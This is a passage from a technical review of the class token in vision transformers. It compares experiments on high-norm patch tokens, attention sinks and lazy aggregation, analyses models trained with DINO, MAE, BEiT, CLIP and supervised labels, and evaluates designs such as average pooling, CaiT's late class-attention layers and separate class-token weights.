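Fully blocking attention from patches to the class token cut the rogue patches' norms by 76% and the class token's attention to them by about 60%. Each tighter limit on this attention lowered the norms further, which is good evidence that it helps cause the high norms. It isn't the only cause, since the rogue patches' norms remained about two and a half times as large as those of the other patches.

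The result also depends on the model. In the 40-layer DINOv2, complete blocking reduced the norms by 89%, almost to the level of ordinary background. In a 24-layer OpenCLIP, it reduced the norms by only 18% and the class token's attention to the high-norm tokens by 10%.

In the 24-layer DINOv2, Ma and colleagues chose the rogue patches for the high attention they received in the last layer. This makes the cause of the drop in attention harder to identify, because almost any disturbance could have produced some of it. The norms are less affected by this problem, since they weren't the basis for the choice.

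Blocking removes the class token's information, but it also increases the attention weights on the other tokens. If a patch had 0.40 of its attention on the class token, its weights on all other tokens grow by two-thirds. If the class token was a sink with a near-zero value, the patch would then receive a much larger update. Keeping the attention weights and replacing only the class token's value with its average would separate the two effects.

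Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why repeated attention to the class token should make patches resemble it. They simplify the model to attention and skip connections, with no MLPs or LayerNorm and with value matrices that change nothing. The class token $h_C$ keeps its direction and doubles in length at every layer, and every patch gives it at least a share ε of its attention. The largest difference between a patch $h_i$ and the class token, relative to the class token's length, is

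$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\max_i \lVert h_i^\ell - h_C^\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_C^\ell \rVert}, \qquad \text{and then} \qquad \rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell$$

The proof tracks the difference $e_i = h_i - h_C$. In each layer, a patch keeps its own difference and adds a weighted average of the patches' differences, with weights that sum to at most 1 − ε. The largest difference therefore grows by a factor of at most 2 − ε, while the class token's length grows by 2. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the bound.

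If every patch gave the class token 0.4 of its attention, the relative difference would shrink to at most 0.8³ = 0.51 of its original size after three layers. With a share of 0.05, the bound guarantees a halving only after 28 layers.

The proposition doesn't explain high-norm tokens, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. It applies equally to all patches, but only a few develop high norms. Under its assumptions, the patches end up with the same norm as the class token, so it gives no reason for some to have ten times the norm of others. It also assumes a fixed direction, which is unrealistic for DINOv2 because its class token changes direction sharply in the late layers.

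Still, the blocking experiment and Jiang and colleagues' neuron experiment may have intervened on two steps of the same process. Attention to the class token could change a background patch enough to activate the neurons, which then produce the high norm. Activating the neurons artificially would skip the attention step.

### The lazy aggregation account

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue instead, in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, that high norms are a late symptom of lazy aggregation, in which a model uses background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. This shortcut works because an image-level label doesn't specify where the object is, most patches are often background, and attention lets object information spread into those patches, where the class token can collect it.

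The main measure is the patch score, the cosine similarity between a final patch token and the class token. A second measure, Point-in-Box, is how often the highest-scoring patch falls inside the box around the object. Convolutional networks have no class token, so the average of their final features is used instead.

| Training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
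|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| DINO | 71.1% | 45.3% | Not tested |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Registers removed the high norms but didn't raise the score. DINO's vision transformer also scored low, although it has no high-norm patches. Background patches can therefore resemble the class token without having high norms. The table would be easier to interpret if it included the chance level, which is about the average share of the image that the box covers.

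In a supervised ViT-B/16, removing more than half the patches from the input image, starting with those most similar to the class token, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Removing the least similar patches first reduced accuracy sharply. Most of the patches that were highly similar to the class token therefore contributed little through their own pixels, so their image-level information must have come from elsewhere.

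To test the role of long-range attention, Shi and colleagues restricted attention in a small vision transformer to local windows. With windows in every layer, Point-in-Box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. In a base-sized model, they used larger patches, which reduce the share of background tokens. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Both results fit their account, but both changes also weakened the classifier.

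However, the similarity between a background patch and the class token doesn't show which way information moved. The class token may have collected information from the patch, as lazy aggregation implies, or the patch may have received information from the class token, as Ma and colleagues propose. Both could also have received the same information from the object's patches. Removing pixels from the input doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

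The accounts are partly compatible, because lazy aggregation explains why training might favour image-level information in the background, while Ma and colleagues identify one route by which it gets there. Neither sequence of events rules out the other, since Shi and colleagues tracked Point-in-Box over training, where it stayed between about 42% and 44% from the start, and Ma and colleagues studied the order of layers in a finished model.

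The class token can't be the patches' only source of class information, since the patches in Vilas and colleagues' supervised model built up this information without attending to the class token.

### Effects on patches and effects on the prediction

Ma and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the swapping experiments in the previous section, where replacing the class token at middle depth hardly changed the prediction. If the class token strongly affects some patches and later attends to them, we might expect a swap to change the prediction more.

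One reason it may not is that the experiments measure different outcomes. Ma and colleagues measured patch norms and attention, then tested tasks that rely on the patches. Blocking the path from the class token raised a segmentation score for OpenCLIP from 33.4 to 40.5 but reduced the high norms only slightly. The class token can therefore affect patch features considerably without changing their norms much. A classifier needs far less from the patches, because many of them contain information about the label and the class token can collect it from the unchanged ones.

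Swapping the class token also removes less than blocking it. Suppose every class token consists of a shared part of length 10 and an image-specific part of length 1, and a patch gives it 0.4 of its attention. If the value matrix changes nothing, the patch receives a shared part of length 4, which a swap leaves in place, and an image-specific part of length 0.4.

| Class token | What the patch receives | Length |
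|---|---|---|
| Its own image's, (10, 1) | (4, 0.4) | 4.02 |
| Another image's, (10, −1) | (4, −0.4) | 4.02 |
| Blocked | (0, 0) | 0 |

After the swap, the patch receives the wrong image-specific information, but in a vector with the same norm as before, so high-norm tokens could still form and serve as sinks. This could matter a great deal. Jiang and colleagues found that removing the high-norm activations from OpenCLIP lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points, and that vectors with no information about the current image restored all the lost accuracy. If the patches depend mainly on the part of the class token that is shared across images, a swap would do little damage even where the path from class token to patches is essential.

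*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that replacing high-norm tokens with nearby ordinary ones in CLIP's final layers improved image retrieval, so a model that needs these tokens in its middle layers may not need them in its final ones.

The experiments also used different models. Huang and Chang's counting model and Vilas and colleagues' classifier were both ViT-B/32, while Ma and colleagues studied models with 24 or 40 layers. In DINOv2, high-norm patches appear only in models with at least 24 layers. Swapping class tokens around layers 13 to 15 of the 24-layer DINOv2, and recording both the patch norms and the predictions, would test the two effects together. If the norms stayed high after swapping class tokens but fell after blocking them, the high-norm patches would mainly depend on what all class tokens have in common.

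## How training method and architecture change the path

Most of the experiments so far studied one or two models at a time, and those models differ in size, training data and objective. When two results disagree, any of these differences could be the cause. Comparisons that vary only the training or only the architecture are better evidence of whether all class tokens follow one path through the layers.

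### Six training methods in one architecture

Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, compared six public ViT-B/16 models with 12 layers each. One learned from ImageNet labels, and another was CLIP. DINO and MoCo v3 learned from unlabelled images by matching different views of the same image, while MAE and BEiT learned by filling in missing patches. These four used the same ImageNet photographs, so the choice of images can't explain differences between them. The supervised model and CLIP trained on larger datasets.

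Attention distance, which applies only to patch tokens, followed much the same course in the early layers of all six models, starting high and falling to a low point around layers 3 to 6. It then rose again in the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, whose last layers had only global heads. It stayed lower in MAE and BEiT, whose late layers still had both local and global heads. Across a wider set of 20 models, the order of the models depended mainly on the training method and hardly at all on model size or patch size.

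In all six models, the patches attend over longer distances in the first layers than a few layers later. Walmer and colleagues contrast this with the results of Raghu and colleagues, who found local heads in the lowest layers and only global ones in the highest. But Raghu's main comparison covered only the two lowest and two highest layers, so it couldn't have shown a dip in between.

The class token's attention also depended on the training method, mostly from the middle layers on. Averaged over 5,000 images, the attention maps from the late layers of DINO and MoCo showed a blob in the centre, where photographers tend to put the main object. The maps of MAE and BEiT were more varied and covered more of the image. In the supervised model and CLIP, attention fell on a few scattered patches, which were nearly the same in every head and layer but changed from image to image.

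Walmer and colleagues call these sparse repeating patterns, and suggest that the layers are no longer processing the scene but computing the final output. Another possible explanation comes from Darcet and colleagues, who found the following year that high-norm patch tokens occur in base-sized supervised and image-text models but not in the original DINO. The sparse patterns appear in roughly the same models. If the scattered patches are high-norm tokens, the class token may be collecting image-level information from them or using them as attention sinks. The maps alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

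For each head in the six models, Walmer and colleagues compared the outline of the object with the patches that received the top 60% of the class token's attention. In every model, the overlap for the best head in each layer levelled off around layers 3 to 6. It then dropped in the supervised model and CLIP as the sparse patterns appeared. A typical head overlaps less with the object than the best head does, but the results show that all six training methods produce some heads that pick out the object long before the last layer.

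### Grouping class tokens without a probe

To measure category information, Walmer and colleagues took the class tokens of 5,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of 50 classes, and sorted them into 50 clusters at every layer. They used k-means, which groups nearby vectors without any labels, and then calculated the purity of the clusters:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{5000}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\max_c\, n_{kc}$$

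Here $n_{kc}$ is the number of images of class $c$ in cluster $k$. A cluster with 60 buses, 30 trucks and 10 boats adds 60 to the sum. If the clusters were random groups of 100, purity would be about 6%, since the most common class in each would have around six images by chance.

This test avoids the objection that a trained probe may learn part of the classification itself. But it is stricter than a probe, because categories have to account for most of the distance between tokens. If brightness affected the class token more than category did, k-means would group the images by brightness, even if a linear probe could identify every category.

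Purity rose with depth in every model except BEiT, where it fell in the last layers. The supervised model had the highest final purity, followed by CLIP, with DINO and MoCo close behind. MAE and BEiT had the lowest, though both were above chance. Purity rose earlier in DINO and MoCo, but in the supervised model and CLIP it rose quickly near the end and overtook them.

In 24-layer versions of the supervised model and CLIP, the curves plotted against relative depth had about the same shape as in the smaller versions, so each layer did about half as much. A statement such as "the class token becomes semantic at layer 8" therefore can't be applied to a model of a different size. Even a relative depth, such as two-thirds of the way through the layers, depends on the training method.

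Walmer and colleagues also used the class token for two tasks without further training. The first is to assign an ImageNet label to an image by comparing it with its 20 nearest neighbours in the training set. The second is to find photographs of the same Oxford landmark, where a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Training | Best ImageNet accuracy | Layer, of 12 | Best landmark score | Layer, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
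| Labels | 83.8% | 12 | 0.45 | 12 |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 12 | 0.40 | 12 |
| DINO | 76.1% | 12 | 0.37 | 12 |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6% | 12 | 0.31 | 12 |
| MAE | 45.2% | 12 | 0.15 | 10 |
| BEiT | 26.8% | 8 | 0.14 | 8 |

The supervised model has an advantage on ImageNet because it trained on those labels. The last layer performs best in all four models whose loss applies to the class token, even for landmarks, which none of them trained on specifically. The models without such a loss peak at an earlier layer.

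### Class tokens without a loss of their own

MAE's 45.2% is far above the chance level of 0.1%, although no part of its loss applies to the class token. MAE's final class token was also as similar to DINO's and MoCo's as to BEiT's under CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same images. MAE's class token apparently gains a good deal of category information from being trained only indirectly, through the patches.

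How much of this information a test finds depends on the method. *Which Direction to Choose?* (2025) reports accuracies of around 50%, no better than guessing in its test, for most of the MAE tokens it examined, while DINO did very well. It suggests that MAE may do poorly because its training has no class-token loss. The nearest-neighbour result shows that MAE's class token still has some category information.

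Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, investigated why MAE's class token is nevertheless a weak summary. In base-sized models, it attended to itself much more than class tokens did in models trained to match views, such as DINO. It spread the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches, with an entropy close to the maximum of ln 196 at every depth. With even attention, an object that covers 30 of the 196 patches gets only 15% of the patch attention, and the background gets the rest.

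In the view-matching models, the class token attended less to itself and more selectively to the patches in deeper layers, so its direct attention narrowed. In MAE, its direct attention stayed broad throughout. Neither pattern fits the claim that the class token starts with a small part of the image and broadens at middle depth.

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning an MAE model for classification made its class token attend to patches much more selectively, but also increased the token's already high attention to itself. They suggest that this extra attention was withdrawn from irrelevant patches. Selective attention therefore seems to come from a loss on the class token, and MAE's architecture doesn't prevent it.

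BEiT's late drop needs a different explanation, since MAE of the same size doesn't have it. MAE has a separate decoder, which researchers discard after training, while BEiT predicts the missing content in its own last layers. Walmer and colleagues therefore think these layers act as a built-in decoder. In support of this, the features in BEiT's late layers resembled those in its early layers more than those in its middle layers, consistent with a return to local detail. Larger MAE models showed the same pattern and reached their best classification accuracy at a smaller fraction of their depth, which suggests that some of their late layers also act as a decoder.

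BEiT's final class token receives no training signal, which may also contribute. MAE's final class token still goes into the decoder, where patches can attend to it. The 24-layer BEiT provides some evidence that the problem is specific to the class token. Its class-token clusters were generally less pure than the base model's, while the clusters of its averaged patch tokens improved.

### DINOv3 and other recent comparisons

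DINOv3 (2025) continues the DINO line with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that DINOv3's developers noticed patch outputs becoming more similar to the class token and losing local information during long training. They added Gram anchoring, a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. The relation between the class token and patches can therefore change during training, even with the same objective and architecture.

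DINOv3 also seems to lose less information in its last layers than other models. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) compares it with a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 on tests of whether two images show the same thing after a rotation. For realistic scenes, probes did well on the early and middle layers of all four model families, but most models lost this information towards the end, while DINOv3 kept it. For images of text, only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it in their final layers.

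The late loss in other models extends beyond rotation. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) measures sensitivity to how the parts of an image are arranged. It was strongest in DINOv2's intermediate layers and declined slightly in the last few. CLIP also lost some sensitivity at the end, though less than supervised models. MAE maintained it better across its layers than CLIP did, despite training on far fewer images. A model can therefore represent the overall arrangement of an image well even if it is a poor source of category labels.

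Some image-level information appears only in the deepest layers. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tested models on matching photographs with pictures of printed words. Performance rose sharply in the deepest layers of CLIP and of a DINOv2 model with 7 billion parameters. A DINOv2 model with 1 billion parameters and an MAE model stayed near chance at every depth. The two DINOv2 models share a training method, so the method alone doesn't determine whether this late rise occurs.

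Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) provide the most controlled evidence on this point in *Growing to See*. They trained pairs of models with the same objective, data, number of steps and final architecture. One model in each pair had all 24 layers from the start. The other started with four layers, and the researchers inserted copies of four existing layers at a time until it had 24.

In the DINOv3 models grown this way, attention changed from local to global at an earlier layer. The grown MAE models alternated between local and global attention in a pattern that matched the four-layer additions. This pattern persisted after long training at full depth, even as the copied layers became less alike. Walmer and colleagues are probably right that the training method matters more than model size, but the order of local and global attention also depends on how the network was built up.

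The different orders of local and global attention didn't make the models worse, so no single order is necessary for a good final representation. With the best growth method for each model, accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 60.3% to 63.6% for MAE, with 20% less computation, and from 83.4% to 83.7% for DINOv3, with 14% less.

### Averaging the patches instead

Average pooling made little difference to accuracy in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' models, but it makes a large difference to the patches. Without a class token, the score for class $c$, leaving out the constant offset, is

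$$s_c = w_c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_L^i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot z_L^i$$

When a model averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token, each patch contributes its own score to the prediction. Training therefore pushes every final patch token directly towards the class of the whole image, even if the patch shows only sky. With a class token, the gradient of the loss reaches the patch tokens only through the class token's attention to them, and it doesn't reach their final states at all.

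Raghu and colleagues trained both versions with the same settings apart from the learning rate, then used CKA to compare single patch tokens in the last layer with the input patches at every position. In the class-token model, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, while tokens at the edge resembled patches along the edges in general. In the average-pooled model, tokens were much less tied to their own positions.

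They also trained linear probes at each layer of ViT-B/32, with ten labelled images per ImageNet class. The two models performed about equally well when each used its own kind of readout, but the information was in different places:

| Tokens given to the probe | Class-token model | Average-pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | Matches the class token until the last several layers, then levels off | Does well in the late layers |
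| One patch token | Does poorly | Poor in early layers, nearly as good as the average at the end |

For most of the network, the average of the tokens is as informative as the class token. The class token becomes more informative only in the last layers, where the average-pooled model instead spreads class information to every patch. The clustering test showed the same pattern for five of the six training methods. Averaged patches and class tokens were about equally pure in layers 1 to 7, and the averaged patches were less pure in later layers. In the supervised model, the averaged patches became purer earlier than the class token did.

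The poor result for single patches seems to contradict Ghiasi and colleagues, who got 75.8% accuracy from one final patch token of a ViT-B/16 that had a class token. This is probably partly because they used the model's own classifier, which had learned from the full training set. A probe with ten examples per class has to separate the category from everything else in the patch token, and local detail may make that harder. The models also differed in patch size and training. Patch tokens therefore stay local in the sense that local information dominates their contents, but they can still hold information about the class.

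### Adding the class token at the end

If the class token pulls ahead only in the last layers, it may not need to be present in the others. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron and colleagues (2021) argue that its early presence can even do harm, because the same weights have to guide attention between patches and prepare a summary for the classifier. Their design, CaiT, separates the two jobs. The patches first pass through ordinary layers without a class token. The class token then joins for a few class-attention layers, in which only the class token changes:

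$$x_{\text{class}} \leftarrow x_{\text{class}} + W_O\sum_{j=0}^{N} a_j v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i \quad \text{for each patch } i$$

The attention weights $a_j$ come from the class token's query and the keys of all tokens, including its own, as in a standard layer. An MLP then updates the class token alone. The patches have no queries in this stage, so information can pass from them to the class token but not back. For an image with 196 patches, each head therefore makes 197 query-key comparisons instead of the 197² = 38,809 in an ordinary layer.

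Touvron and colleagues tested the idea on DeiT-Small, a 12-layer supervised model. They first inserted an ordinary class token at different depths, then added class-attention layers.

| Design | Class token joins after layer | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers, class token from the start | 0 | 79.9% |
| Ordinary layers, late class token | 2, 4 or 8 | 80.0% |
| Ordinary layers, late class token | 10 | 80.5% |
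| Ordinary layers, late class token | 11 | 80.3% |
| Average pooling | Never | 80.3% |
| 9 ordinary and 3 class-attention layers | 9 | 79.6% |
| 10 ordinary and 2 class-attention layers | 10 | 80.3% |
| 11 ordinary and 1 class-attention layer | 11 | 80.6% |
| 12 ordinary and 1 class-attention layer | 12 | 80.8% |
| 12 ordinary and 2 class-attention layers | 12 | 80.8% |

The gains are small, and some of these differences may be noise. Touvron and colleagues consider a difference of 0.13 points in another test unlikely to be significant. In that test, leaving the class token out of its own keys and values lowered accuracy from 83.44% to 83.31% in a 36-layer model. But the table is good evidence that a supervised classifier loses no accuracy if its class token is missing from the first 10 or 11 layers. At least for this task, the patches don't need it there either.

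A model trained with a late class token avoids a loss like the 5.6 points that Ghiasi and colleagues measured in an already trained model. CaiT shows that a model can be trained to work without a class token in its early layers, but it doesn't show that the token has no role in the early layers of a standard model.

The class token's attention changes even within CaiT's short second stage. In the example images that Touvron and colleagues show, the class token attends mainly to the object in the first class-attention layer and to more of the surroundings in the second. CaiT is the only one of these designs in which the class token's attention broadens, and this happens after all the patch processing has finished.

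CaiT's advantage doesn't carry over to every training method. Marouani and colleagues trained a large version with the DINOv2 method, and it scored 84.0% on ImageNet, against 85.3% for the standard design. They then gave both models an attention bias, a learned extra key and value in each head that serves a purpose similar to registers. With it, CaiT scored 85.2% and the standard design 85.4%.

They don't explain why the bias helps CaiT so much, but attention sinks are a plausible reason. Fesser and colleagues found that the class token is the main sink in the early layers of DINOv2. CaiT has no class token in those layers, so the extra key would replace it as a sink. If so, a standard model may need the class token in its early layers as a place to direct unneeded attention, even when it doesn't need the token as a summary.

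*RADIO1D* (2026) adds evidence that image-level information can gather in patches without a class token. It compares DINOv3 with SigLIP 2, an image-text model that has no class token in its layers and summarises the patches with a separate attention step at the end. DINOv3's patch features follow the shapes in the image smoothly. In SigLIP 2, three patches, at the same positions in every image, act as summaries of the whole image. Ma and colleagues identified the class token as a source of such information in DINOv2, but it can't be the source in SigLIP 2.

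### Separate weights for the class token

Marouani and colleagues separated the class token from the patches less drastically than CaiT does. The class token stays in every layer and exchanges information with the patches in both directions, but some weights process only the class token. They got the idea after finding that the LayerNorm before attention already separates the two kinds of token.

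In a 24-layer DINOv2 model, that effect was strongest in the first layers and near the end. The researchers suggest that early separation matters because the class token starts as a learned vector quite unlike any patch, and that late separation matters because the class and patch tokens are close to the output, where they have different training objectives. Attention and the MLP instead make the class token and patches more similar.

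They trained new versions of this model, all with an attention bias, and tested each with linear classifiers. ImageNet accuracy measures how well the class token classifies images, and the segmentation score, averaged over three datasets, measures how well the patch tokens label regions.

| Weights that the class token has to itself | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
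| None | 85.4% | 64.5 | None |
| Normalisation, all layers | 85.1% | 65.6 | 0.05% |
| Normalisation, plus everything in the first half | 85.1% | 65.7 | Not given |
| Normalisation, plus everything in the second half | 85.2% | 64.5 | Not given |
| Normalisation, plus everything in all layers | 85.0% | 65.9 | Not given |
| Normalisation, plus queries, keys and values in the first third | 85.2% | 66.6 | 8% |
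| Queries, keys and values in the first third only | 85.4% | 64.7 | Not given |

Marouani and colleagues conclude that separate weights help in the first half of the network but not in the second. This holds against the standard model, since segmentation rises by 1.2 points with separate weights in the first half and stays the same with them in the second. But both versions also have separate normalisation in every layer, which alone adds 1.1 points. Compared with a model that has only separate normalisation, separate weights in the first half add just 0.1 points, and those in the second half cancel the 1.1-point gain.

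The best version separates only the queries, keys and values, and only in the first third of the layers, which adds one point to the gain from separate normalisation. Without separate normalisation, the same change adds only 0.2 points to the standard model. Separating the MLPs in the first third as well lowers the score to 65.6 and brings the extra parameters to 30%. None of these versions needs more computation per image, because every token still passes through the same number of operations.

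It is therefore unclear why giving the two kinds of token different weights doesn't help in the late layers, where LayerNorm separates them strongly. The researchers suggest that the tokens share a representation space by then, so further separation has little effect. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why the gain from normalisation is lost.

The benefit of separate weights also depends on the training method. With the DINOv2 method, the best version improved segmentation in a large model, whether the model had registers, an attention bias or neither. In a base-sized supervised model, one segmentation score rose from 25.4 to 26.3, but a large supervised model didn't benefit. The large model's patch features got worse in the second half of training with or without separate weights. The researchers attribute this to training without a loss on the patches.

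In all these versions, the class token's accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the standard model's. Sharing weights with the class token seems to harm the patches somewhat, but it does almost no harm to the class token.
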